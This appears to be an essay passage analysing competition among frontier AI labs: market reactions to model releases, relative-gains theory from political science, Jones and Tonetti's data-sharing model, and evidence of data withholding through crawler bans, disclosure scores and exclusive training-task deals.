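Revenue is rising at several AI companies at once, which shows that they are not dividing up a fixed amount of money. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million by June 2026, and Anthropic's revenue was catching up with OpenAI's. Their suppliers' revenue is also growing. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, took in $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

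Business stealing can happen even when every lab is growing. Suppose lab A's revenue rises from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year and lab B's from $5 billion to $25 billion. If A would have reached $40 billion without B's latest model, that model cost A $10 billion. A's loss has to be measured against what it would have earned without that model, which nobody can observe directly. If A had already run out of chips, it might have lost nothing, because it couldn't have served the customers B took.

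Revenue is not profit, either, and Nvidia's sales are largely other companies' costs.

Share prices should reflect expected costs as well as expected sales. Taboga used them to compare the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, measuring the change in closing prices over a window of a few days for each. The window for R1 begins four days after its release, because prices moved only once investors had seen analyses and user numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so their figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) have figures only for Kimi K3.

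| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | – | −35.1% |
| OpenAI futures | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | – | −1.8% |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount both times, but the biggest losers were different. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. If good models needed so little computing, the world might need fewer chips, which would hurt Nvidia.

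Kimi K3 gave investors no such reason to expect lower demand for chips. Running Artificial Analysis' full set of tests cost only 29% less with K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 mainly added another expensive, near-frontier model to the market, and shares in Z.ai and MiniMax, which sell similar models, fell furthest.

Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open-weight models, but none fell by more than 1.3% in July, and Xiaomi rose by 3.9%. They have large businesses in areas like cloud computing, apps and devices, which a competitor's better model does not replace and may even help. This roughly fits Bloom and colleagues' market measure, since business stealing should be worst for firms that sell the same product to the same customers and milder for firms that earn most of their money elsewhere.

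The study doesn't show that the releases caused these changes. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chipmakers while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga did not adjust for any of this and chose the windows partly from market commentary. Other news may have pushed prices either way, so the true effects could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

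Even a perfectly measured fall in share prices would not show whether the contest was zero-sum. The table leaves out Moonshot's gain, because Moonshot had no listed shares, and the savings of customers who got a good model for less. Adding up the percentages also would not give the total value lost, because a 4.6% fall at a company as large as Nvidia can wipe out more value than a 35% fall at a much smaller one.

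Share prices are also forecasts, and investors can be wrong. Nvidia's share price fell after R1 because investors expected weaker demand for chips, yet its quarterly revenue nearly doubled between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Cheaper models led people to use far more AI. Investors may also have overestimated how much Z.ai would lose to Kimi K3. The market reactions are reasonable evidence of which companies compete most directly, but weak evidence of how much each will eventually gain or lose.

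### Relative gains between states and firms

Political scientists have argued for decades about how much states mind each other's gains. Realists, who emphasise conflict between states, start from anarchy, meaning that no authority can make states keep their promises. A partner may later become an enemy, so a state has reason to worry about any deal that strengthens its partner more than itself. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, concluded that states will turn down such deals even when they would gain a lot from them.

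Grieco expressed this worry as a formula, in which *V* is a state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is the state's sensitivity to the gap:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied Grieco's formula to a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60. With *k* = 0.7, the first state's payoff is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it accepts. With *k* = 0.8, the payoff is −3, so it refuses. Lieshout objected that the formula therefore allows deals that Grieco's conclusion rules out.

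The formula is a version of the two-lab illustration and can be rearranged to give *w* = *k*/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 0.7 corresponds to a *w* of about 0.41, and *w* never reaches 1, however large *k* becomes. A state of this kind would always benefit from an exchange in which both sides gained equally, though it would prefer to receive without giving once *k* exceeded 0.25. But it would refuse some lopsided deals with a larger total gain, so for rivals this sensitive to the gap, how evenly a deal divides the gains can matter more than their size.

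Lieshout also pointed out that the alternative to a deal may be worse than the present situation. A state may resent an ally's larger gain but still accept the alliance if a third state would otherwise destroy it. Similarly, two AI powers facing a serious shared hazard might each accept a safety agreement that slightly favoured the other, provided each believed in the danger and thought the agreement would reduce it.

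The number of competitors also matters. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) argued that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters less when there are more. Adding a third lab to the illustration shows why. Suppose each lab cares only about the gap between itself and the average of its two rivals. If two labs exchange methods and leave out the third, each gains 12 while its rivals' average rises by 6, so each comes out 6 ahead and the third falls 12 behind.

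The total is still zero, but two of the labs now have a reason to cooperate. A lab that shares without getting anything back also loses less than before, because giving a method to one of two rivals raises the rivals' average by only 5. Such sharing is now worthwhile when *w* is below 0.4 instead of 0.2. Publishing the method leaves the threshold at 0.2, because both rivals then gain 10. Labs that mind each other's progress may therefore form small clubs that share with members and keep others out.

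Snidal acknowledged that relative gains could still shape cooperation when a few states dominate. His argument is therefore less reassuring for frontier AI if Späth is right that the United States and China are competing mainly with each other. Because there are many labs but only two leading governments, companies may find it easier than governments to form useful partnerships.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, offered a different explanation in the same year as Snidal. He argued that states care about their own welfare and mind a partner's larger gain when the partner could use it against them by force. When war is too costly to be attractive, they can tolerate unequal gains. On this view, *w* rises when an AI lead becomes useful for attack or coercion and falls when other forces, such as nuclear deterrence, make the lead harder to exploit.

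I find Powell's explanation the most useful for comparing states with firms.

Firms can't use force against competitors, and courts will enforce most contracts between them. One lab can compensate another for a loss, buy a stake in it or license a method on terms that limit its use. A lab minds a rival's progress mostly for commercial reasons, such as customers who won't come back or investors who prefer the leader. These reasons can be strong, but a large enough payment can usually outweigh them. Governments have fewer ways to compensate each other for a military disadvantage, and no court can make them keep an agreement.

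The difference already shows in disputes over Chinese models. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025. A bill in the US Congress, which had not passed by August 2026, would bar federal agencies from using AI developed by foreign adversaries, with some exceptions. In July 2026, a large group of US technology companies, including most of the country's AI labs, signed an open letter setting out the drawbacks of blanket bans. According to Taboga, these include Western firms losing access to cheap models and US suppliers facing less pressure to improve.

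## Why firms withhold data they could share

In the two-lab illustration, a lab that minded its rival's progress shared its method only if it got something in return. That could be payment, but in Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hold back most of their data even though they can sell it to one another and keep the original. They do so because they fear creative destruction, the replacement of an established firm by a newcomer with something better.

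### How sharing raises output

The running example is self-driving cars. *N* firms each make their own kind of car, and firm *i* produces output *Y*ᵢ from labour *L*ᵢ and data *D*ᵢ:

*Y*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ^*η* × *L*ᵢ

Here *η* is the importance of data. At *η* = 0.06, a firm that doubles its data and keeps the same workers produces about 4% more. Each unit of output that people consume also generates one unit of data, as driving a car produces recordings that help to improve it. A firm can learn from its own customers and from other firms' customers:

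*D*ᵢ = [*αx* + (1 − *α*)*sN*] × *Y*ᵢ

Here, *x* is the share of its own data that the firm uses, *s* is the share of each firm's data that other firms get, and *α* is the weight of a firm's own data relative to everyone else's. Nonrivalry enters through *N*, because each firm can use all the shared data.

Putting the two equations together gives output per person:

*y* = *N*^(1/(*σ* − 1)) × ([*αx* + (1 − *α*)*sN*] × *ν*)^(*η*/(1 − *η*))

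The first factor is the benefit of variety, which is larger when customers are less willing to substitute one variety for another (a low *σ*). The second factor is the benefit of data, where *ν* is the number of workers per firm. Its exponent is a little larger than *η* because a better product sells more and so generates more data.

If firms share nothing, the term in square brackets equals *αx* no matter how many firms there are. If they share, it grows with the number of firms, so a larger economy makes every firm more productive. This scale effect raises long-run growth from 0.67% to 0.79% a year in Jones and Tonetti's numerical example. The increase in growth requires the number of firms receiving each firm's data to keep rising. If each firm sold its data to only ten others, output would be higher than without sharing, but long-run growth would still be 0.67%.

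A case with five firms is closer to frontier AI. Suppose *η* is 0.06, own data and others' data have equal weight (*α* = 0.5), each firm uses all its own data, and firm size stays the same. Without sharing, the bracket is 0.5. If each firm shares 13% of its data, the bracket rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.13 × 5 = 0.825, 1.65 times as much. The exponent is 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064, and 1.65 raised to that power is 1.03.

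| Share of data that each firm shares | Bracket | Output compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | – |
| 13% | 0.825 | +3% |
| 56% | 1.9 | +9% |
| 100% | 3.0 | +12% |

The equation works for a large number of firms but slightly overstates the gain for five, because it counts a firm's own data again as part of the shared data. If the pool included only the four rivals' data, full sharing would add about 11%.

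The first 13% of data shared brings a quarter of the possible gain, and the last 44 percentage points bring only another quarter. All these gains depend heavily on *η*, and the value of 0.06 is close to a guess. Jones and Tonetti worked backwards to it from the assumption that data accounts for no more than about 5% of GDP. Later estimates fall on both sides of that. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) calculates that US GDP from 2003 to 2018 should have been 3% to 6% higher each year to count the data that customers hand over in part payment for goods and services. *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) puts the value of data at only about 1.5% of GDP. If 1.5% is right, *η* is about 0.02, and full sharing among the five firms adds less than 4%. At *η* = 0.12, the highest value in the numerical example, it adds 28%. An AI lab presumably depends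 on data far more than the average firm does, so the higher values may suit it better.

### What a firm risks by selling

In the model, firms sell data to an intermediary, which bundles it and sells the same bundle to every firm. Since all the firms are alike, each pays as much for the bundle as it earns from its own data. A firm that sold no data could still buy the bundle, so firms sell their data for the income rather than to gain access to the bundle.

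Selling has a cost, because the more that competitors know about a firm, the likelier it is that a newcomer will take its place. Jones and Tonetti assume that this happens at the following yearly rate:

replacement rate = (*δ*₀/2) × *s*²

With *δ*₀ set at 0.4, a firm that sold all its data would face a rate of 20% a year and could expect to survive five years. The rate rises with the square of the share sold, so the first sales add little risk. A firm that sells 13% of its data faces a rate of 0.3% a year, while one that sells 56% faces 6.4%. Each firm sells data until the income from selling a little more no longer makes up for the added risk to its future profits.

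Jones and Tonetti compare the firms' choice with that of a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about people's consumption and privacy. The planner doesn't mind when a firm fails because, as they explain in a later article, the knowledge of how to make the product survives under a new owner. They also consider what happens if consumers own and can sell the data about themselves, or if the law bans all data sales between firms.

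| Who decides | Own data used | Data sold to others | Replacement rate per year | Consumption | Welfare (planner = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 56% | 56% | 6.4% | 45.3 | 100 |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 4.8% | 44.7 | 99.5 |
| Firms | 100% | 13% | 0.3% | 40.7 | 92.5 |
| Nobody (sales banned) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 22.4 | 39.6 |

When firms own the data, consumption is about 10% lower than under a social planner, mostly because firms don't share their data. Withholding it also gives people some privacy, worth about 3% of consumption, although that isn't why firms do it.

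Consumers sell almost as much data as the planner would like because they lose nothing when one company replaces another. They sell a little less because firms' market power keeps the price of data too low. This result also requires that consumers be unable to promise their data to a single firm. If they could, firms would pay them for exclusive access, and other firms would again be unable to use the data.

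These figures come from the 2019 working paper, in which firms sell 26% as much data as consumers would. The version in the *American Economic Review* a year later reaches the same conclusions, and *Open access* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of it, gives the figure as 25%. Slides that Jones and Tonetti presented in March 2020 give higher shares (66% for the planner, 59% for consumers and 16% for firms). These shares don't follow from the parameters listed with them, but the ratio of the firms' share to the consumers' is about the same.

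An agreement among the firms to share data would not necessarily help. Under the model's assumptions, a firm is worth its yearly profit divided by the sum of the replacement rate and 2.5%, the rate at which people discount the future. A firm that sells 13% of its data is therefore worth about 35 years of profit, and one that sells 56% is worth about 11. If all the firms signed a binding agreement to share as much as the planner would, their current owners would lose roughly two-thirds of their wealth, even allowing for the higher output. The established firms would refuse to sign, unlike the two labs in the earlier illustration, because the gains go to consumers and newcomers.

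That changes if the established firms replace each other, which Jones and Tonetti mention as an alternative assumption. One owner would then gain what another lost, so as a group the owners would lose nothing through replacement and would share in the higher output. A club that pooled data among its members and kept it from newcomers could have the same effect. A merger could too, and Jones and Tonetti point out that all the firms in their model would like to merge into one.

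### How the result depends on risk and privacy

Nobody has measured *δ*₀ either. The share that firms sell is inversely proportional to the square root of *δ*₀, so firms sell twice as much if the risk is a quarter as large. The planner's and consumers' shares don't depend on *δ*₀. They depend on privacy, which firms ignore in this model.

| | Baseline | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
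| Replacement risk, *δ*₀ | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Firms sell | 13% | 57% | 8% |
| Weight on privacy | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Planner shares | 56% | 100% | 25% |
| Consumers sell | 49% | 100% | 22% |

At the baseline, sharing all of one's data with every firm is as bad as losing about 10% of one's consumption. If people cared much more about privacy and the risk *δ*₀ were 0.1, firms would sell 26% of the data, while the planner would share 25%. Firms would then sell close to the optimal amount, but only by coincidence. If the risk were lower still, they would sell too much.

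Jones and Tonetti tried combinations across these ranges. With *η* at 0.06, welfare was on average 5.5% higher when consumers owned the data than when firms did, and in the worst case it was 0.2% lower. Within the model, the finding that firms withhold too much is therefore fairly robust, but the 13% figure is not.

### From 87,000 firms to five labs

Banning sales has such a large effect in the numerical example because the example describes an economy of about 87,000 firms with around 950 workers each. When 87,000 firms each share 13% of their data, every firm has access to thousands of times as much data as it collects. Even with an exponent of 0.064, that raises output by about 80%, and a ban eliminates the whole gain. Among five firms, a ban would reduce output by 3%. The fall from 40.7 to 22.4 is therefore not a valid estimate of the effect of secrecy in AI, which has far fewer firms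 than the example.

A firm also has more reason to withhold data when it has few competitors. In the model, each firm is so small that its data makes no noticeable difference to any competitor. But a lab with four close rivals knows who would use its data and which customers they might win with it.

Firms have less reason to withhold data when they expect their lead to be short. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm that sells no data is never replaced. Suppose every firm faces a 20% yearly risk of replacement whatever it does. Its future profits are then worth less, so it has less to lose by selling. Adding this risk to their model raises the share of their data that firms sell from 13% to 38%. A lab that expects rivals to catch up within months might therefore be willing to sell data, while a lab that hopes to make its lead permanent would guard its data closely.

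The model also assumes that all data expires at the end of each period, so that buyers have to keep coming back. Much of an AI lab's data lasts longer than that. A lab that sells a copy of its archive can't take it back when competition intensifies, which makes the sale riskier. How long data lasts depends on what it is about. Farboodi and Veldkamp derive a depreciation rate for data that firms use to forecast something that changes over time:

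depreciation rate = 1 − 1/(*ρ*² + *v* × *Ω*)

*Ω* is the precision of the firm's forecast, *v* is how much the thing being forecast changes from one period to the next, and *ρ* is how persistent those changes are. With *ρ* = 1 and *v* × *Ω* = 0.25, the firm loses 20% of its precision each period. If its forecast were four times as precise, it would lose 50%. So a lead in data about something changeable, such as what customers are asking for this month, is hard to maintain and might not be worth guarding for long. Data on how to prove a theorem stays useful longer.

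In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms get data as a by-product of selling things, so they would collect it even if they had to share it. But the paper lists a weaker incentive to collect or create data as a drawback of forced sharing, and this drawback could be substantial for AI labs. As in Arrow's dilemma, a lab that pays doctors to write training tasks might stop if its rivals got the tasks for free.

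The planner limits sharing only to protect privacy, and the model doesn't include any risk that sharing makes a catastrophe more likely. If that risk were as harmful as the loss of privacy, the planner's share would fall from 56% to 40%. It would fall to the 13% that firms choose only if the privacy loss and danger from full sharing were together as bad as losing 86% of consumption. A moderate hazard therefore justifies some withholding, but much less than firms do. Some data also makes everyone safer, and Jones and Tonetti raise the possibility of compulsory sharing for particular kinds, such as airplane safety data after a crash.

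The comparison with a planner no longer holds under military rivalry, because the planner counts everyone's consumption and doesn't care which firm survives, while a government cares a great deal if the survivor is foreign. A government would want its own firms to share data with each other but not with foreign firms. One question in the slides is what would happen if China required its firms to share and the United States did not. In the five-firm example, a country whose labs shared everything would produce about 12% more than one whose labs shared nothing. This advantage would increase domestic cooperation, but it would also give each government a reason to keep data inside its borders.

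Consumer ownership may work less well for AI too, because the people and organisations whose data is useful often aren't ordinary consumers. A driver doesn't care whether Tesla or Waymo wins. But a bank whose staff discuss its plans with a chatbot has competitors of its own, and a publisher may be competing with the chatbot that learned from its articles. Banks and publishers like these might fear replacement as much as the firms in the model do. If they held the property rights, they could share less than the 49% in the table.

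### Do the benefits of data run out?

Jones and Tonetti assume that doubling a firm's data always raises output by the same percentage, however much the firm already has. Farboodi and Veldkamp object that this ignores what firms use data for, which is prediction. A forecast can't be better than perfect, and some events are random, so no amount of data will predict them. In the simplest version of their model, the expected quality of a firm's product is:

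quality = *Q* − 1/*Ω* − *u*

*Q* is the quality that a perfect forecast would allow, *Ω* is again the precision of the forecast, and *u* is the loss from events that nobody can predict. When firms pool independent data, their precisions add. Suppose *Q* is 10 and *u* is 1, so quality can never exceed 9. If five firms each have a precision of 1, pooling their data raises quality from 8 to 8.8, a gain of 10%. If they each have a precision of 20, pooling raises it from 8.95 to 8.99, a gain of less than half a percent.

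If frontier labs are like the second group, little is lost when they withhold data from each other, but they may have more reason to withhold it. Suppose a newcomer with a precision of 1 pools data with four established firms that each have a precision of 20. The newcomer's quality rises from 8 to almost 8.99, while the established firms' quality rises to the same level from 8.95. The established firms give up almost their entire advantage for very little gain. The newcomer can instead gather data by selling a worse product, which in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model can mean losing money at first. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days.

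Jones and Tonetti replied to an earlier version of this objection that they chose their formula for convenience and suspected that the benefits of broad sharing would survive with bounded returns. They also cite image recognition tests on 10 million to 300 million images, in which error rates fell by a little under 6% with each doubling of the number of images and, in the larger of two studies, showed no sign of levelling off. They are right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on how close firms are to the ceiling, and a steady fall in errors doesn't necessarily produce a steady rise in the product's value.

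Farboodi and Veldkamp make an exception for data that firms use for research, and this exception matters for AI. A better forecast in research can lead to a lasting improvement in the product, and the next forecast adds another. Growth can then continue even though each forecast can only be so good, so they recommend measuring research data separately from other data. Training data seems to belong mostly in the research category, while records used to predict which subscribers will cancel belong with the other data. The case for sharing is therefore stronger for training data, and so is a rival's interest in obtaining it.

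The two models also differ on whether withholding is a problem. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's basic model, the market outcome is efficient even though data is nonrival. They assume that a firm loses some fraction of the data it sells, since otherwise every firm would sell everything to everyone. This loss can represent privacy rules, the cost of making the deal or the market power that the seller gives up. Treating it as a loss to society makes sense for the first two but less sense for market power, because what the seller loses there is largely a gain for its competitors and their customers. Jones and Tonetti's model handles market power better because its planner ignores such transfers.

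Some uses of data only shift profit from one firm to another. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the market produces too much data when firms can use it for business stealing. In the extreme case, one firm's gain from its data equals the other firms' losses, and the data has no value to society. Sharing such data more widely would not benefit society, so withholding it does no harm.

### Data that only one firm can use

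A commentary from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research centre, argues that Jones and Tonetti have misdescribed their own model and that it is really about specificity, meaning how much less an asset is worth to anyone but its current owner. If Tesla has organised its data so unusually that it can't use recordings from Uber and Waymo, sharing has no scale effect, even though Tesla could copy them for free.

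The commentary offers two examples. Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University's law school asked engineers and executives how they would use data exported from Facebook to compete with it. The answers suggested that there was too little data to rebuild Facebook, and that it was too tailored to Facebook to be much use for anything else. When the casino company Caesars Entertainment went through bankruptcy, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but according to an official report, it would be hard to sell because another company would struggle to merge it with its own programme.

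Contrary to one of the Center for Growth and Opportunity's criticisms, the model's equation remains defined if other firms' data is useless, because the bracket still contains the firm's own data, *αx*. The bracket also contains only the firm's own data in the case where the law bans sales. Nonrivalry and specificity are also separate properties, since a nonrival file can be useless to everyone else.

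But the point about usefulness is sound, and it matters more with five firms than with 87,000. If a firm's own data had a weight of 90% instead of 50%, full sharing among the five would raise output by about 3%, not 12%. Jones and Tonetti partly accept this limitation, noting that their model treats every firm's data as equally useful to every other firm and so might fit a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy.

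Frontier AI is probably closer to radiology than to casino loyalty programmes, because labs train similar kinds of models on text, code and graded tasks. A well-written medical question with a reliable answer can help any of them, so a lab that withholds such questions is keeping back data its rivals could use almost immediately. Records of which of two answers a user preferred may be less useful to other labs, because they concern one particular model's answers.

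## Measuring how much data AI developers keep to themselves

Here, a lab is hoarding data if it withholds data that other labs could use at little cost, and does so to keep an advantage over them. A lab is not hoarding if it withholds patients' records to protect the patients, won't discuss a collection of copyrighted books because it fears a lawsuit, or locks away data on making viruses to prevent misuse. A lab can have several of these reasons at once, and keeping an advantage is the one it would least like to admit.

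There are ways to tell these reasons apart. If privacy is the only concern, a company should be willing to share its data once the personal details are removed. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical manufacturer that gives an AI provider twenty years of equipment-failure records. The provider can delete every name and serial number, and its system will still learn which faults the manufacturer watches for and which repairs work. A manufacturer that still objects after those deletions is protecting its know-how. If copyright is the concern, a lab should be more open about text it has licensed than about text it has scraped.

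Neither concern explains why a lab would pay a supplier extra not to sell the same data to anyone else, so the price of exclusivity is probably the best evidence of hoarding.

### Web text and licences

Most of the measurements cover web text, which is withheld mainly by websites rather than AI developers. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that collect pages) what they may load, although compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public text collections. In mid-2023, about 1% of the collections' tokens came from sites that completely barred at least one of seven organisations' AI-related crawlers. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. For the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45%. The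 share closed to any particular lab was lower, because a site counted if it barred even one crawler.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, later checked the million most-visited websites. The table below includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on.

| Crawler barred | Share of tokens from the largest sites in one collection, April 2024 | Share of the top million sites, August–September 2025 |
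|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Google, for search | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The first column counts text and the second counts sites, so the lower figures for 2025 don't mean sites opened up again. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that bans on AI crawlers kept growing, while bans on Google's search crawler stayed level. Popular sites are the most restrictive, and a quarter of the top thousand bar OpenAI's crawler. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default. Over the following six months, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026).

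The sites' motives are largely commercial. In mid-2025, according to Cloudflare, Google's search crawler loaded about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's. Longpre and colleagues also checked whether sites' terms of service prohibited using their content to build competing services. These sites are protecting their business from AI companies, which is different from one AI company withholding data from another, and many would probably sell their data. Sites bar OpenAI's crawler by name more often than any other, but they also allow it by name more often than any other. *terms.txt* (2026) interprets this as a sign that sites are using robots.txt as a substitute for negotiation.

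It is harder to establish whether the resulting licences are exclusive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others. An exclusive licence would produce this pattern, but so would a non-exclusive licence that no other lab had paid for yet. Lists of deals suggest an active market. *AI Licensing* (2025), a list that the copyright holders' group Copyright Alliance last updated in October 2026, describes licensing markets as "robust and expanding". Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Even non-exclusive licences can favour rich labs, because a newcomer now has to pay for text that older labs collected for free.

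### What labs disclose

Labs could describe their data without handing it over, but most disclose very little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclosed about their main models. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including the largest sources of licensed text and of user data. Five more cover the data's properties, such as its size, its mix of languages and whether any outsider has access to it.

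| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta publish their weights, yet they score about as low on data as labs that don't. The scores are getting old, since they describe models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

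In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though stricter indicators may explain part of the fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, which is a clearer sign of growing secrecy.

Wan and colleagues think lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, so the fear is reasonable. But fear of lawsuits doesn't easily explain why only IBM named its licensed sources, since a lab has permission to use licensed text. Confidentiality clauses don't fully explain it either, because companies generally got credit in the index if they said a contract prevented them from answering. Competitive secrecy seems a likely reason for the rest, though a lab might also worry that listing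 what it licensed would draw attention to what it didn't.

### User conversations and business records

Data from users, a by-product of serving customers, fits Jones and Tonetti's model best. In a later article, Jones and Tonetti point out that people get Gmail and Tesla's cars partly in exchange for giving the company exclusive rights to their data. The same could be true of chatbots. Wan and colleagues report that developers train on user data, and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. But a lab that refuses to sell its users' conversations may be protecting its users, its lead or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone.

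Companies that don't train frontier models are sometimes willing to sell their data. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人Pro, suppliers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a work task. The founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice on where models were heading, and the friend suggested selling the app's data instead.

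In an August 2026 auction, Google offered $10 million for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt US carrier, beating a $7.5 million bid from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI labs. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the sale included about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. Google's offer comes to less than two cents a message, even if everything else in the sale was worthless.

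Google said a third party would remove all personal information before Google received the data. Bomey reported that the sale left out passenger profiles and frequent-flyer information, but *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) lists booking and frequent-flyer information among the contents.

Spirit sold its records only after it had stopped flying, when it had creditors to pay and no competitive position to lose. An airline still in business could also remove the names from its emails, but it would have to consider what other airlines might learn from them. Jones and Tonetti's model would predict this, although one bankruptcy is not much evidence. It is also unclear whether Google has the right to be the only buyer.

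### Training tasks and environments

The price of exclusivity is best documented for reinforcement learning. Labs buy tasks along with environments, which are simulated settings where a model can practise, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment suppliers and AI labs. Most put the price of a task at between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost about $300,000.

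Two founders of supplier companies independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Suppose a lab can buy a task for $1,000 if the supplier can also sell it to others, or for $4,500 if it can't. A lab that buys the exclusive deal pays an extra $3,500 just to keep the task from its rivals.

The higher price makes up for the supplier's lost sales. Copying the task costs almost nothing, so a supplier that could sell it to four or five labs at $1,000 each would want at least $4,000 or $5,000 to sell it to only one. The premium therefore roughly matches the number of large labs that might buy the same task.

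A lab could have an innocent reason to pay for exclusive access to a task. It might want to use the task as a secret test and worry that the answer would spread if other labs had it. However, one employee of a supplier estimated that requests for training tasks outnumbered requests for test tasks by 10 or 20 to one.

The number of exclusive deals is unknown. 硅星人Pro mentions reports of exclusive buyouts. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, describes startups that "build and sell them exclusively to a handful of large closed labs". That could mean that each environment goes to one lab, or only that open developers are left out. Prime Intellect also has an interest in making the problem sound serious.

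Labs can avoid the question by building tasks themselves, and one founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Barber and Denain list several reasons, including not having to pay the supplier's profit margin and keeping training priorities confidential. The second reason is competitive, but it concerns what a lab is working on as well as the tasks themselves.

### Shared suppliers and substitutes

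Rival labs often buy data from the same companies. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that developers of open models and other companies are now adopting what Mercor built for the frontier labs. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants to sell to Chinese model developers.

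Even if a contract prevents Mercor from selling one lab's tasks to another, Mercor can hire the same specialists to write new ones. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models. A lawyer who has written a contract question for one lab can write a similar one for its competitor. Under an exclusive contract, the competitor therefore has to pay for the work again, but it can still get the same kind of data.

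Labs that share suppliers also have a security reason to keep work in-house. Mercor suffered a breach of 4 terabytes of data in 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

For web text, anyone can still download free substitutes, including the collections that Longpre and colleagues audited and two later ones, FineWeb and its educational subset FineWeb-Edu. Over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text from before 2024 comes from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. Since data is nonrival, the bans did not remove existing copies, but they do keep new text out, which matters more for news than for explanations of algebra.

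Public training tasks are a weaker substitute for private ones because many are faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public set of programming problems, and 硅星人Pro reports that 59.4% of a sample of 138 problems had substantial flaws. Labs that buy private tasks are paying in large part for someone to check them.

Synthetic data, which models produce, can also replace some private data. A lab can have a model attempt a task many times, then train on the attempts that a grader marks as successful. This makes private human-written solutions less valuable, but it makes good environments and reliable graders more valuable, and labs can keep those private too.

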